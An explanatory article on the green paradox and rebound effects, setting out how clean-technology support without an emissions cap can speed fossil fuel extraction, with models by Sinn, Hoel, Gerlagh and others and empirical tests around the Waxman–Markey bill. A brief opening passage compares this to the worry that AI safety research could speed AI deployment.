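# The Green Paradox and Rebound Effects: When Clean-Technology Support Without Limits Backfires, and the Comparison with AI Safety Research

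## How support for clean technology could raise emissions

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, the main cause of global warming. A government can act on these emissions directly, with a legal cap or a tax. It can also support alternatives to these fuels by paying for research on solar cells, subsidising wind farms, or requiring fuel suppliers to blend in biofuel. Technology-first policy is support of this kind without a binding limit on emissions. A binding limit is a legal cap that holds an outcome below the level it would otherwise reach.

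Economists have asked whether technology-first policy can leave emissions higher than if the government had done nothing. Fossil fuel owners who expect to lose customers may sell sooner, which is known as the green paradox. People may also use more energy services when those services become cheaper, which is known as the rebound effect.

Some people have a similar worry about AI safety research, the technical work meant to make AI systems reliable, well-behaved and hard to misuse. The research may make these systems easier to release and so speed up their development. No law caps the total risk, so the additional systems could add more risk than the research removes.

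A carbon price and a wind subsidy both help wind farms, but a carbon price also encourages other ways to cut emissions. As van der Ploeg and Withagen explained in *Global Warming and the Green Paradox* (2015), it gives people a reason to save energy, burn gas instead of coal, capture carbon dioxide, and leave the costlier oil and gas fields alone. A wind subsidy makes wind power cheaper but doesn't change the cost of burning coal. A cap fixes the quantity of emissions and lets the market set the price. Technology-first policy sets neither a carbon price nor a limit on emissions.

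Governments still have reasons to prefer clean-technology subsidies to carbon taxes. Subsidies are easier to sell to voters, as *Unintended Detrimental Effects of Environmental Policy* (van der Werf and Di Maria, 2011) notes. Ministers also fear that a carbon price at home will drive heavy industry abroad. A cheap substitute for oil seems to offer lower emissions without the lost jobs, and *Too Much Oil* (Gerlagh, 2010) examines this hope.

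### Sinn's argument

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn named the green paradox. His argument in *Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008) starts from the fact that burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whatever the fuel or the efficiency of the engine. Apart from storing the gas underground or growing forests to absorb it, the only way to keep it out of the atmosphere is to extract less fuel. A wind turbine therefore reduces emissions only if some owner leaves fuel in the ground that they would otherwise have extracted.

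If fossil fuel owners stick to their extraction plans whatever the price, new wind farms push down the price of fuel until other buyers take what the wind farms' customers no longer need. The world then burns as much fuel as before and uses the wind power in addition. Sinn offered this case as a teaching device, but he thinks it is closer to the truth for oil than for most goods. A carmaker who loses customers builds fewer cars, but oil already exists and costs little to extract, so its owner mainly decides when to sell it.

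Take a barrel that costs $10 to extract and sells for $65, roughly the averages that Sinn gives for 2006, and suppose that money in the bank earns 4 percent a year. An owner who sells today clears $55 and has $57.20 in a year's time. An owner who waits will do equally well only if the price has by then risen by $2.20, to $67.20. In symbols, owners are indifferent between selling now and selling later when

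i = Ṗ / (P − g)

where i is the interest rate, P the price, g the cost of extracting one unit, and Ṗ the rise in the price over the year. Here 2.20 divided by 55 gives 4 percent.

The $55 is the scarcity rent, the part of a resource's price above its extraction cost, which owners earn because the stock is finite. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling showed that in a competitive market this rent rises at the rate of interest, a result now called the Hotelling rule. If the rent rose faster, owners would hold their fuel back, which would raise today's price. If it rose more slowly, they would sell now and invest the money, and today's price would fall.

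When extraction costs are constant, Sinn's condition and Hotelling's rule are equivalent, since any rise in the price is an equal rise in the rent. Sinn lets the cost rise as the easy deposits run out. The rent then grows at less than the interest rate, because the higher cost absorbs part of each price rise. The owner still makes the same comparison, because waiting leaves the deposit, and therefore the cost of the next barrel, unchanged.

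Suppose the government now announces a research programme that will make electric transport cheaper next year but not today. Owners who had expected next year's oil price to be $67.20 now expect $66. Waiting would earn them $56 after costs, while selling now and banking the proceeds would earn $57.20, so they sell now. The extra supply lowers today's price until both choices earn the same, at about $63.85 if next year's price stays at $66. At the lower price people burn more oil this year, before the programme has replaced any.

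Most real policies also reduce demand today, which weakens the incentive to sell early. Sinn states his rule for which effect is stronger most plainly in an introductory comment for the Review of Environmental Economics and Policy (2015). The rule depends on the fuel price cut that a policy would cause at each date if owners did not react, discounted to the present. If the discounted cut grows over time, owners sell earlier. If it stays the same, they change nothing, and if it shrinks, they wait. At 4 percent interest, a cut of $5 a barrel today and $7.40 in ten years leaves extraction unchanged. A cut of $5 today and $15 in ten years speeds it up, while a constant $5 cut slows it down.

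So a policy's strength matters less than whether owners expect it to get stronger, and how fast. Sinclair (1992) made much of this argument earlier in *High Does Nothing and Rising Is Worse*, writing that the key decision for the owner of an oil well is "not so much how much to produce as when to extract it". In Sinclair's growth model, under simple conditions, a constant tax rate on energy reduces owners' rents but doesn't change when they extract. Extraction slows only if they expect the tax to fall.

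Sinn added a political forecast and extended the argument well beyond taxes. As the world warms, he expects voters to demand more wind and solar power, better insulation and tighter rules, and oil producers to anticipate this. No government can credibly promise that its climate policy will weaken. Subsidies for clean energy would then have the same effect as a rapidly rising tax.

The argument depends on some strong assumptions. Owners must look ahead and believe that the policy will arrive and work. They must also be able to pump faster at a reasonable cost. In Sinn's model, the market eventually burns the entire stock, so a policy can change only when the fuel is burned.

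Sinn believes that some of this has already happened. In the Review of Environmental Economics and Policy, he blames the fear of green policy for decades of cheap oil after the early 1980s. He also points to Germany, which has less than 2 percent of the world's lignite (a soft brown coal) but 17 percent of the market, and asks what besides fear of the Green Party could explain mining it so quickly. This evidence is weak because, as Sinn himself notes, owners in unstable countries also pump quickly for fear of a coup or confiscation, which would produce the same low prices. He also concedes in the same article that economists had done very little empirical work on the paradox.

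### Weak and strong forms

Selling fuel earlier does not necessarily cause more harm overall, so Gerlagh distinguished between a weak and a strong green paradox. A weak green paradox occurs when a climate measure, or the expectation of one, raises emissions in the near term. A strong green paradox occurs when the measure raises the present value of all climate damage, which is the sum of present and future damage with later damage discounted at the rate of interest. The weak form can occur without the strong one. If the clean substitute becomes cheap enough that some fuel stays in the ground permanently, the benefit of lower total emissions may outweigh the harm from earlier emissions.

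The timing of emissions matters even if the total stays the same. Van der Werf and Di Maria point out that forests and oceans absorb part of the carbon dioxide in the air each year, so a delay gives them more time to absorb it. Gerlagh gives an economic reason. He assumes that the damage from an additional tonne grows over time, but more slowly than the interest rate. Suppose a tonne emitted today does $50 of damage, this figure grows by 2 percent a year, and the interest rate is 4 percent. The same tonne emitted thirty years from now does damage worth about $28 today, so emitting it now instead adds about $22 of damage.

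Researchers disagree about how much the timing of emissions matters. Van der Ploeg and Withagen cite an expected atmospheric life of 300 years for 80 percent of carbon dioxide and thousands of years for the rest, so delaying emissions by two or three decades gives forests and oceans only a little more time to absorb them. Some climate scientists therefore prefer to set a budget for all the carbon that humanity ever emits, arguing that peak warming depends on the total. Anyone who accepts that view will worry less about a weak green paradox and more about how much fuel stays in the ground. Sinn disagrees, seeing no reason why a smaller final total should count for more than a slower pace of emissions. The case for caring about timing is much weaker without discounting.

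### Leakage

Fuel that one group of buyers gives up can also go to other buyers in the same year. Leakage occurs when cutting emissions in one place raises them elsewhere, often because the cut lowers the world fuel price. If a country cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes and the cheaper fuel leads other countries to emit 4 million tonnes more, leakage is 40 percent. If fuel owners sold the same amount at any price, as in Sinn's argument, it would be 100 percent.

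If a group of countries adopts a cap and tightens it year by year, world emissions can in principle rise. Fuel owners expect tighter limits later, so they sell more now, and the countries outside the cap burn both this additional fuel and the fuel that the group gave up. Sinn compares such owners to a farmer who "harvests in a drizzle because he expects a downpour". When he wrote, the countries with binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, burned only 29 percent of the world's carbon, so most of the market was free to respond. Sinn proposes a worldwide limit on quantities, though he dislikes the idea of a central body administering it.

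### Rebound and backfire

Energy efficiency can disappoint for a much more ordinary reason. A driver who buys a more economical car pays less for each kilometre and may drive further. The money left over may go on a flight. The rebound effect is the share of an expected energy saving lost because people and firms respond by using more:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If engineers expect a measure to save 100 units of energy and it saves 70, the rebound is 30 percent. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should use 10 fewer. If its owners run it a little longer, which keeps their home cooler but uses 1 of the 10 kilowatt-hours saved, the rebound is 10 percent.

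Backfire occurs when the response to a measure is large enough to increase what the measure was meant to reduce. For energy, that means a rebound above 100 percent. If a measure expected to save 100 units of energy instead raises consumption by 20, the rebound is 120 percent of the expected saving. The English economist William Stanley Jevons suggested in 1865 that efficiency could raise industry's energy use in this way, but Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire in the research up to 2015.

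Rebound and the green paradox can both cause a well-meant measure to end in more energy use than its designers expected, but they have different causes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The green paradox requires forward-looking owners of a scarce resource. Owners gain little by extracting sooner if scarcity rent is small, which may be the case for coal. Gerlagh notes that coal is cheap partly because market participants do not regard it as scarce in the way that oil and gas are. Rebound requires only users who respond to a lower cost. The green paradox can also begin earlier, because a research programme that has so far produced only publicity could set it off if oil producers believe the publicity, while rebound cannot begin until somebody's costs have fallen.

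A binding annual cap on total emissions from every emitter keeps both responses from raising emissions above the cap. Drivers may still drive more, and owners may still want to sell early, but if one person emits an extra tonne, someone else must emit a tonne less.

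## Research on cheaper renewables in place of an emissions limit

In June 2001, President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, calling it "fatally flawed" in *Remarks on Global Climate Change* (Bush, 2001). He objected that it exempted India as well as China, then the world's second-largest emitter, and expected it to cause layoffs in the United States and raise consumer prices. He offered a National Climate Change Technology Initiative in its place, which would fund research at universities and national laboratories and demonstrations of technologies such as fuel cells.

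Six years later, in *Remarks During a Meeting on Energy Security and Climate Change* (Bush, 2007), Bush told a meeting of the largest economies that energy security and climate change "share a common solution: technology". He said his government had spent nearly $18 billion on clean and efficient energy technologies since he took office. He wanted countries to agree on a long-term goal for world emissions but let each choose how to work towards it.

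The policy went somewhat beyond research. Bush asked Congress to require the use of 35 billion gallons of renewable and other alternative fuels in 2017. In April 2008 the White House announced a national goal of stopping the growth of American emissions by 2025, with the later decline depending on technology (*Fact Sheet*, 2008). Neither step legally capped emissions.

Michael Hoel, an economist at the University of Oslo, started from this policy in his theoretical paper *Bush Meets Hotelling* (2008). He asked what happens to emissions if the research makes renewable energy cheaper while countries still have no effective climate agreement.

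### Hoel's model of the fuel market

In Hoel's model, many competing owners hold a fixed stock of fossil fuel, C₀, which costs nothing to extract. A renewable substitute does the same job and is available in unlimited amounts at a constant cost of b per unit. Economists call this a backstop. Successful research lowers b, but fossil fuel remains cheaper to produce.

Countries differ in how much they care about the climate. Each sets a carbon tax equal to w, the amount it is willing to pay to avoid burning one unit of fuel. Buyers compare the fuel price plus the tax, p + w, with the cost of the substitute, b, and choose the cheaper. If the substitute costs $80 and the tax is $30, the country burns fossil fuel until the fuel price reaches $50. If research lowers the cost of the substitute to $40, the country switches once the fuel price reaches $10. Countries with w close to zero switch last,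 and those with w above b never buy the fuel. Hoel suspects that the high taxes of some European countries reflect altruism, because the damage these countries' emissions do at home can't easily explain them.

Adding up all countries' purchases gives world demand for the fuel, X, which depends on both p and b. Two conditions then determine the starting price, p(0), and the date T when the fuel runs out:

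∫₀ᵀ X(p(0)eʳᵗ, b) dt = C₀

p(0)eʳᵀ = b

The upper equation means that buyers use exactly the available stock between today and date T. Under Hotelling's rule, the fuel price grows at the interest rate r, and the lower equation means that it reaches the substitute's cost just as the last unit sells. If owners still had fuel at that point, they could never charge more for it and would have done better to sell it earlier. If the fuel ran out sooner, anyone who had held some back could have sold it at a higher price.

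### When extraction speeds up and when it slows

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that no country taxes carbon, that buyers use 10 − 0.1p units of energy a year at price p, that the interest rate is 3 percent, and that the stock of fuel is 293 units. With a backstop at $80, the fuel price starts at about $17.80. Producers extract about 8.2 units in the first year, and the stock lasts 50 years.

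Suppose that research halves the cost of the backstop to $40. If the fuel still lasted 50 years, its price would be half as high at every date, starting at about $8.90. At those prices, buyers would want about 396 units over the 50 years, 103 more than exist. The price therefore starts above $8.90, at about $12.60, but still well below the original $17.80. First-year extraction rises to about 8.7 units, and the stock lasts about 38 years instead of 50.

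The better substitute replaces no fuel in the first year, because at $40 it still costs three times as much as the fuel. So far it has only changed what owners expect to earn later. If the harm from each unit burned grows by 1 percent a year, the present value of all the damage rises by about 4 percent, so both the weak and the strong green paradox occur.

Hoel analyses a slightly more complex version of this case, in which some countries don't tax carbon and the rest tax it so heavily that they never buy the fuel. A cheaper substitute lowers the fuel price without changing anyone's choice between the two energy sources today, so the untaxed countries burn more. The same thing happens if every country's tax is zero or very small.

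Extraction slows in Hoel's opposite case, where people use the same amount of energy whatever it costs. Suppose, with the same stock and interest rate, that the world needs 10 units of energy a year and that carbon taxes are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Lowering the backstop price from $80 to $40 then cuts first-year extraction from about 6.9 units to about 3.8, and the fuel lasts 105 years instead of 65. Extraction slows because countries with mid-range taxes switch to the cheaper substitute immediately, while cheaper fuel doesn't lead anyone to use more energy.

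The real world lies between these cases. Hoel shows that extraction is more likely to speed up if energy use responds strongly to price, and if the fuel is scarce. When the stock is very large, as it may be for coal, the price cannot fall much, so the main effect of a cheaper substitute is that some countries switch to it. Existing carbon taxes also affect the outcome, because a cheaper substitute displaces the most fuel when many countries are already close to switching. Research and carbon taxes can therefore make each other more effective.

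Hoel did not estimate how much Bush's spending lowered the cost of renewables, or whether any oil producer reacted to it. The model shows under what conditions emissions could rise or fall, but not by how much.

### How a cheaper substitute can reduce welfare

Hoel argues that the timing of emissions matters even without discounting. If the world burns its fuel slowly enough for forests and oceans to keep up, the carbon in the air climbs steadily to its long-run level. Burning the same fuel quickly pushes the carbon well above that level before it falls back, and temperatures could be higher for several centuries.

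Hoel also works out a condition under which delaying emissions always reduces the damage. At an interest rate of 2 percent, the condition is that the harm from an additional tonne in the air never rises above 3.4 times its current level. He thinks this probably holds.

A cheaper substitute then affects welfare in three ways. Every country eventually uses the substitute, so all gain from its lower cost. The fall in the fuel price mostly moves money from owners to buyers, but it also brings a small net gain before counting climate damage. A country with a carbon tax values its last unit of fuel at p + w and pays the owner only p, so it benefits from buying a little more. The climate effect adds to these gains if extraction slows and reduces them if it speeds up.

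The climate loss can exceed both gains. Hoel's example is a group of countries that suffer greatly from warming and have already stopped using fossil fuel. They gain nothing from cheaper fuel, but they bear much of the harm when other countries burn it sooner. Under an efficient worldwide agreement, a cheaper substitute would always raise total welfare.

Hoel thinks better renewable technology can play an important role alongside an agreement that limits emissions directly, but cannot be expected to replace one. He does not conclude that governments should slow research.

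### Whether all the fuel gets burned

Much depends on the assumption that the world eventually burns all its fossil fuel. Gerlagh compared the amount in the ground with the amount that could safely be burned. A high chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees required emissions from 2010 onwards to stay well below 500 billion tonnes of carbon. Conventional oil and gas contained roughly 190 to 390 billion tonnes, coal another 500 to 1,000 billion, and unconventional sources such as tar sands between 150 and 1,000 billion. Staying within the limit means leaving much of this fuel unburned, so the important question is whether a cheaper substitute will lead owners to leave it in the ground.

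Gerlagh worked out the effect of a cheaper substitute under three sets of assumptions. If the fuel stock is fixed and the backstop is a perfect substitute, both the weak and the strong green paradox always occur, because a cheaper backstop lowers the fuel price at every date and buyers use up the same total sooner.

The strong paradox disappears when extraction costs rise with the total amount already extracted. Owners stop when the next unit would cost as much to extract as the backstop costs to produce. Gerlagh assumes that the cost rises by a constant amount, η, for each unit extracted. If ψ is the cost of the backstop and s is total extraction, then owners stop when

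ηs = ψ, or s = ψ/η

Suppose extraction costs start at zero and rise by $1 for every four units extracted. Owners then extract a total of 320 units if the backstop costs $80 and 160 if it costs $40, so halving the cost of the backstop halves total extraction.

The weak paradox remains, because the better backstop reduces the scarcity rent that owners of the cheaper deposits still earn. With the same demand and interest rate as in the first illustration, extraction starts at about 7.2 units a year instead of 6.5, but it ends after about 25 years instead of 91. The present value of the damage falls by more than a quarter.

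Gerlagh's proof assumes that extraction costs and demand are both linear. Gerlagh also sketches, without a full proof, the case where costs rise very steeply as the last deposits run out. A cheaper backstop then leaves little additional fuel in the ground. Making an expensive backstop slightly cheaper increases the damage, while making an already cheap one cheaper still reduces it. Hoel similarly concludes that when costs rise steeply, the harm from faster extraction can outweigh the benefit of extracting less in total. The outlook is better if the last fuel to be replaced is coal with fairly flat extraction costs, because a small fall in the price of renewables could then make a large amount of it unprofitable.

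Neither form of the paradox occurs in Gerlagh's remaining model, where the fossil fuel stock is fixed but the substitute gets more expensive as its output grows. Renewable energy can follow this pattern because good wind sites are limited and a grid that relies heavily on wind and sunshine needs storage. Gerlagh assumes that the first units of the substitute cost less than extracting fossil fuel, so some renewable energy sells from the start. When the substitute improves, it takes more of the market immediately. The fuel price still falls, which encourages people to burn more, but with linear demand, fossil fuel loses more sales to the substitute than it gains from the lower price. Owners therefore extract less at first and take longer to use up the stock.

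However, the benefit can be very small. Suppose the fuel costs $10 a unit to extract, and the cost of the substitute starts near zero and rises by $50 for each additional unit supplied per year. Demand, the interest rate and the stock of 293 units are as before. If research halves the cost of the substitute at every level of output, initial extraction falls from about 7.4 to 7.3 units a year and the fuel lasts 62 years instead of 61. Research no longer backfires in this case, but the present value of the damage falls by less than 1 percent because the world still burns all the fuel.

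Hoel also considers an imperfect substitute but finds that it makes faster extraction more likely. Gerlagh's substitute can serve every use, at a rising cost, while Hoel's is cheap for some uses, such as electricity, and useless for others, such as much of transport when he was writing. Fuel owners can keep selling to those other users after power stations have switched. These users pay less for the fuel than they otherwise would have, so they eventually use more of it. That leaves less for the power stations, which use up their share sooner.

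Gerlagh argues that even under the strong paradox, a cheaper energy source may be worth inventing because, climate damage aside, consumers gain more than fuel owners lose. But governments would then have no environmental reason to support it more than other useful research. He recommends starting with measures that reduce emissions soon, such as saving energy and burning gas instead of coal, rather than relying mainly on long-term solutions.

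### Research whose success is uncertain

Hoel and Gerlagh treat the fall in costs as certain, although a government that pays for research can't know whether it will succeed. In *Technology Treaties and Fossil-Fuels Extraction* (Strand, 2007), countries sign a treaty that raises the chance of finding an energy source that would make fossil fuels redundant. An owner who waits to extract fuel then risks being left with something worthless. If the interest rate is 3 percent and the chance of a discovery is 5 percent a year, the owner will wait only if the scarcity rent will rise by about 8 percent a year until the discovery happens.

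In Strand's simulations, expected extraction is faster for the first 5 to 10 years if the new technology could arrive immediately, and for 12 to 15 years if it can't arrive for at least 10 years after the treaty. A long delay makes the problem worse because owners have more time to sell while fossil fuel has no competitor. The new technology still ends the use of fossil fuels when it arrives, which could leave some unburned, so total emissions may rise or fall. *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg, 2018) points out that total emissions may also fall because producers who expect the new technology may explore less and so find less oil.

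### Carbon capture compared with renewables

The Bush programme also funded technology that could make fossil fuels more valuable. In his 2007 speech, Bush said the government had spent more than $2.5 billion on "clean coal" since 2001, and he hoped coal plants would capture and store their carbon emissions. Carbon capture and storage lets a power station burn fuel while keeping most of its carbon dioxide out of the air.

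Hoel and Jensen (2010), in *Cutting Costs of Catching Carbon*, compared carbon capture with renewables in a two-period model. In the first period, no government taxes carbon and only ordinary fossil-fuel power is available. In the second period, governments set a carbon tax high enough to keep total emissions under a limit, and both renewables and carbon capture are available. Fuel owners know this in advance and choose when to sell.

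Consider a plant with carbon capture that needs 1.25 units of fuel to produce one unit of power, because the capture equipment uses energy. If its other costs are $15 per unit of power and power sells for $40 per unit, the plant can pay up to $20 for each unit of fuel. If research reduces its other costs to $10, it can pay up to $24. In the full model, the price of power also falls somewhat, so the fuel price still rises, but by less than $4. Fuel that owners keep for the second period is then worth more, so they sell less in the first.

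Cheaper renewables have the opposite effect. If they lower the price of power from $40 to $35, the original plant can pay only $16 for its fuel. Keeping fuel for later becomes less attractive, so first-period emissions rise.

The advantage of carbon capture depends on which of its costs fall. If research reduces the extra fuel a plant needs to capture carbon, the plant gets more power from each unit of fuel, and the effect on the fuel price is unclear. The advantage also depends on the lack of a tax in the first period, because with an efficient tax in both periods, a fall in the plant's other costs doesn't change the timing of extraction.

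Hoel and Jensen find that cheaper carbon capture raises welfare more than cheaper renewables do when the total cost saving is the same. Cheaper renewables can even reduce welfare if the world uses very little renewable energy to begin with, because the saving then applies to only a small amount of power, while early emissions can still rise substantially.

The main model fixes total emissions in advance, so cheaper renewables can't reduce them. In a version where total emissions can change and extraction costs can rise, cheaper renewables still increase early emissions, but they lower total extraction, total emissions and climate damage. Cheaper carbon capture reduces both early emissions and climate damage, although owners extract more fuel overall. The case against renewables is therefore much weaker in this more realistic version.

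All of this assumes that governments will eventually tax carbon. Without a tax or a rule, a power company has no reason to pay for capturing its carbon dioxide, however cheap that becomes, whereas renewables could one day compete on price alone. Hoel and Jensen acknowledge this and say that renewables may deserve more support if governments never adopt a climate policy. When they wrote, no full-scale plant with carbon capture was operating. A government that turns to technology because it doesn't want to limit emissions would take a considerable risk by relying on carbon capture.

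### Subsidies compared with added capacity

Research can also remove a physical limit on clean energy. Better batteries, for example, would let a power grid use much more wind power. *Three Degrees of Green Paradox* (Gronwald, Long and Roepke, 2017) compares such a breakthrough with a subsidy for the clean energy a country can already produce.

In their model, clean energy costs more than oil at first, and producers can supply only a limited amount of it each year. Only oil sells in the early decades. Once the oil price has risen to the cost of clean energy, both sell side by side, with clean energy at full capacity. When the oil runs out, clean energy alone can't meet demand, so its price stays well above its cost. The owner of the last barrel of oil can hope to earn that same price.

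The main version sets clean capacity at 5 units and the final price at 15. The table gives the results when the government does nothing, pays a 25 percent subsidy, or raises capacity by 20 percent. Damage is the present value of climate damage in the model's own units.

| | No policy | 25 percent subsidy | 20 percent more capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting oil price | 2.82 | 2.66 | 2.72 |
| Year clean energy starts selling | 53 | 21 | 63 |
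| Year oil runs out | 217 | 228 | 216 |
| Climate damage | 1,712 | 1,611 | 1,753 |

Both policies lower the starting price of oil, so people burn more of it at first, which is the weak paradox. But the subsidy brings clean energy into use 32 years earlier. Clean energy then replaces some of the oil people would have burned, so the remaining oil lasts longer and damage falls by 5.9 percent. The subsidy doesn't change the final price of 15, which depends only on how much clean energy producers can supply after the oil is gone.

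Added capacity lowers the final price from 15 to 14. Oil owners expect to earn less at the end, so they sell more at the beginning, and the cheaper oil keeps clean energy out of the market for another nine years. Damage rises by 2.4 percent, a strong green paradox. For comparison, an ideal carbon tax would reduce damage by about 11 percent.

*Simultaneous Supplies of Dirty Energy and Capacity Constrained Clean Energy* (Gronwald, Long and Roepke, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, models two oil deposits, one of them dirtier and more expensive to extract. In this model, the subsidy reduces damage by about 10 percent and added capacity increases it by nearly 3 percent.

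Welfare can rise even when climate damage increases, since people also benefit from having more energy. In the 2017 version, added capacity raises total welfare from 12,973 to 13,174 before counting the cost of building it. Gronwald and colleagues use the term "extreme green paradox" for a policy that reduces total welfare. When they assume climate damage is eight times as severe, added capacity has this effect, reducing welfare from 990 to 893. The subsidy still raises welfare in that case, to 1,735.

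The subsidy's advantage disappears when clean capacity is already large. With 15 units of capacity instead of 5, clean energy can meet nearly all demand at a price close to its cost, much like the unlimited backstop in Hoel's model. The same subsidy then raises damage slightly, from 1,886 to 1,894, and reduces welfare.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Gronwald and colleagues based the ratio between oil and clean energy costs on the world oil market, but they chose several other values arbitrarily and used an interest rate of only 1 percent. Their model also assumes that extraction costs don't rise as the oil runs down, so the world always burns the entire stock. Gerlagh's result suggests that if costs did rise, added capacity could leave some of the oil in the ground.

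## The Waxman–Markey bill and the price of oil

Models of the green paradox assume that fuel owners react to policies that governments have not yet adopted. To test this, an economist needs daily records of what traders expected, which are rare. Such records exist for the American climate bill of 2009 because people could bet on whether it would pass.

In March 2009, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, two Democrats in the House of Representatives, published a draft bill to create a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them. The cap was to begin in 2013 and reduce emissions by 83 percent by 2050. The House passed the bill three months later, and the Senate spent the next year on a similar one. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2013) described the effort as the closest the country had come to a federal carbon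 price. Senator Lindsey Graham, the most prominent Republican supporter, withdrew in April 2010, and the Democrats gave up in July.

Traders placed the bets on Intrade, an Irish prediction market. One of its contracts paid $1 if the United States established a cap-and-trade system for emissions by the end of 2010, and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents meant traders put the chance at about 30 percent. The price peaked at 57 cents when the House passed the bill and eventually fell to zero.

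### Oil prices when the odds changed

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, compared this contract with 24 oil futures, for delivery 1 to 24 months ahead, using data from May 2009 to December 2010. An oil future fixes a price today for oil delivered in a later month, so its price is roughly what traders expect oil to cost then. If the green paradox is real, futures prices should fall whenever the bill becomes more likely to pass.

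Norman and Schlenker illustrate the reasoning with a fixed stock of oil that costs nothing to extract, and a cap that holds consumption 83 percent below its initial level from 2050. Without the cap, consumption would stay above that level until 2110. The cap therefore prevents owners from selling some of their oil in those decades, and they sell most of it before 2050 instead. With an interest rate of 3 percent and the demand response they assume, first-year consumption rises by about a fifth and the oil price falls by more than a quarter. The real effect should be much smaller, because the illustration caps oil consumption worldwide and the bill covered only the United States.

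Their regression takes this form:

Δy = α + βΔx + γΔz + ε

Here Δy is the percentage change in a futures price on one day, and Δx is the change in the bill's chance of passing. Δz is the percentage change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, and is included to remove the effect of general economic news. α is the contract's average daily change in that month, and ε is the part of the price change that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient of interest, β, is the percentage change in the oil price if the bill goes from having no chance of passing to being certain to pass.

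In the December 2024 version of the paper, β is −3.44 using all 420 trading days. If the bill's chances rise by 10 percentage points, the futures price falls by 0.34 percent, or about 28 cents on an $80 barrel. The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.87 and a 95 percent confidence interval for β from −7.1 to 0.2. It is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level.

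On the 26 days when the Intrade price moved by at least 5 cents, the estimate is −7.08 and is significant at the 1 percent level. Norman and Schlenker argue that oil traders notice major political events, while many small moves on Intrade are noise. But 26 days are too few to estimate reliably how the oil price normally responds to share prices. When they use all 420 days to estimate that response, while still estimating a separate effect for the days with large moves, the effect on those days shrinks to −4.01.

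Some of the large moves also look like noise. The contract fell by 10 cents on 11 May 2009, rose by 20 cents the next day and fell by 10 cents the day after. Norman and Schlenker found a news story for each large move but acknowledge that they don't know what the bettors were reacting to. Few people were betting, and the median volume on days with any trading was 12 contracts. If the regression includes only days with at least that much trading, the estimate is −4.09 with a standard error of 3.09, which is no longer significant.

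### Other explanations for the fall

Cheap oil might have made the bill easier to pass, so the oil price could have moved the odds. Norman and Schlenker think this unlikely, because the large moves in the odds mostly followed political negotiations scheduled well in advance. They also tested whether oil prices moved the day before the odds did and found no sign of it (the estimate is −0.88, with a standard error of 2.25). In a stricter version that puts two neighbouring days of betting into one regression, however, the same-day effect drops to −2.78 and is no longer statistically significant.

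Traders might also have expected the bill to slow the economy, which would reduce demand for both oil and metals. Copper is a good comparison because its price, like oil's, rises by 0.84 percent when the S&P 500 rises by 1 percent. Norman and Schlenker found no significant effect of the bill's chances of passing on the prices of copper (−1.59), aluminium (+1.32) or steel (−0.65). But the copper estimate has a standard error of 2.35, so copper could have fallen as much as oil without the test detecting it.

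The bill's chances of passing had a slightly larger effect on the price of oil for later delivery, which fits a lasting change in the oil market. A cold winter or a broken pipeline mainly affects the price of oil for delivery soon. From 1990 to 2022, on average, only 13 percent of a change in the current price carried over to oil for delivery in two years. Norman and Schlenker attribute the larger effect on later deliveries to the time it takes to drill new wells.

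American stocks of crude oil also fell when the bill became more likely to pass. Scaled up to certain passage, the estimated drop is 4.75 percent, which is again significant only at the 10 percent level. If buyers had suddenly wanted less oil, stocks would have risen. Norman and Schlenker therefore take the drop as a sign that sellers were bringing oil to market earlier.

They looked for the same reaction to two court cases. In June 2015, a Dutch court unexpectedly ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below the 1990 level by the end of 2020. Oil futures fell by 0.5 to 0.9 percent that day, after adjusting for share prices. In December 2006, newspapers reported that Justice Anthony Kennedy, the swing vote on the US Supreme Court, seemed to side with states that wanted federal regulation of carbon dioxide from cars. Futures fell by about 0.5 percent.

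Both falls are in the expected direction, but the price of oil often moves by more than 1 percent in a day for unrelated reasons. The Netherlands also uses very little of the world's oil, so the ruling could matter only if traders expected other countries to follow. For the fall to match the Waxman–Markey estimate, the ruling would have had to raise the chance of equally large restrictions elsewhere by 12 to 20 percentage points in one day, which is a large effect to expect from one Dutch judgment.

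### From a lower price to higher consumption

Norman and Schlenker convert the price effect into a change in consumption using an existing estimate that oil use rises 0.6 percent in the long run when the price falls 1 percent. A price fall of 3.44 percent implies that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by about 2 percent before the cap took effect. They calculate that the debate alone added about one day's worth of world oil consumption over the 20 months.

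Norman and Schlenker's May 2024 version gave a range of 2 to 4 percent, with the upper figure based on the 26 days of large moves. The December version kept only the lower figure. The study was still a working paper in December 2025, when Schlenker presented it at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the abstract for that talk gave the older range.

The 2 percent figure is an inference from prices, since nobody observed the additional consumption. It assumes that the bill affected buyers only by making oil cheaper, but buyers can also anticipate a carbon price. An airline may order more efficient planes, and a haulage company may put off buying another diesel lorry. They would then need less oil over the next two years, and the price would fall because of lower demand.

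This explanation also fits the other evidence. Buyers replace equipment gradually, so the price of oil for later delivery would fall the most. Anyone storing oil would expect it to be worth less later and would sell some now, so stocks would shrink. The same price changes could therefore accompany a fall in oil consumption.

In the May version, Norman and Schlenker found no consistent change in American oil output, but they did not expect one over such a short time. They also could not tell whether the shift came from the expected regulation, from policies that other countries might copy, or from more competition in fuel markets. The futures contracts they used extend only two years ahead, which is too short to show whether producers would eventually drill fewer wells, as the economist Ryan Kellogg has modelled.

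### Coal and the collapse of the Senate bill

Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, studied the same legislation through coal prices, focusing on one event: Graham's withdrawal over the weekend before he and two other senators were due to present their bill. If the prospect of a carbon price had been holding coal prices down, they should have risen when the bill collapsed. In the 2013 working paper, Lemoine found that they rose by $1.30 per short ton (907 kilograms). Lemoine avoided Intrade because so few people traded there and because bettors might have been watching fuel prices.

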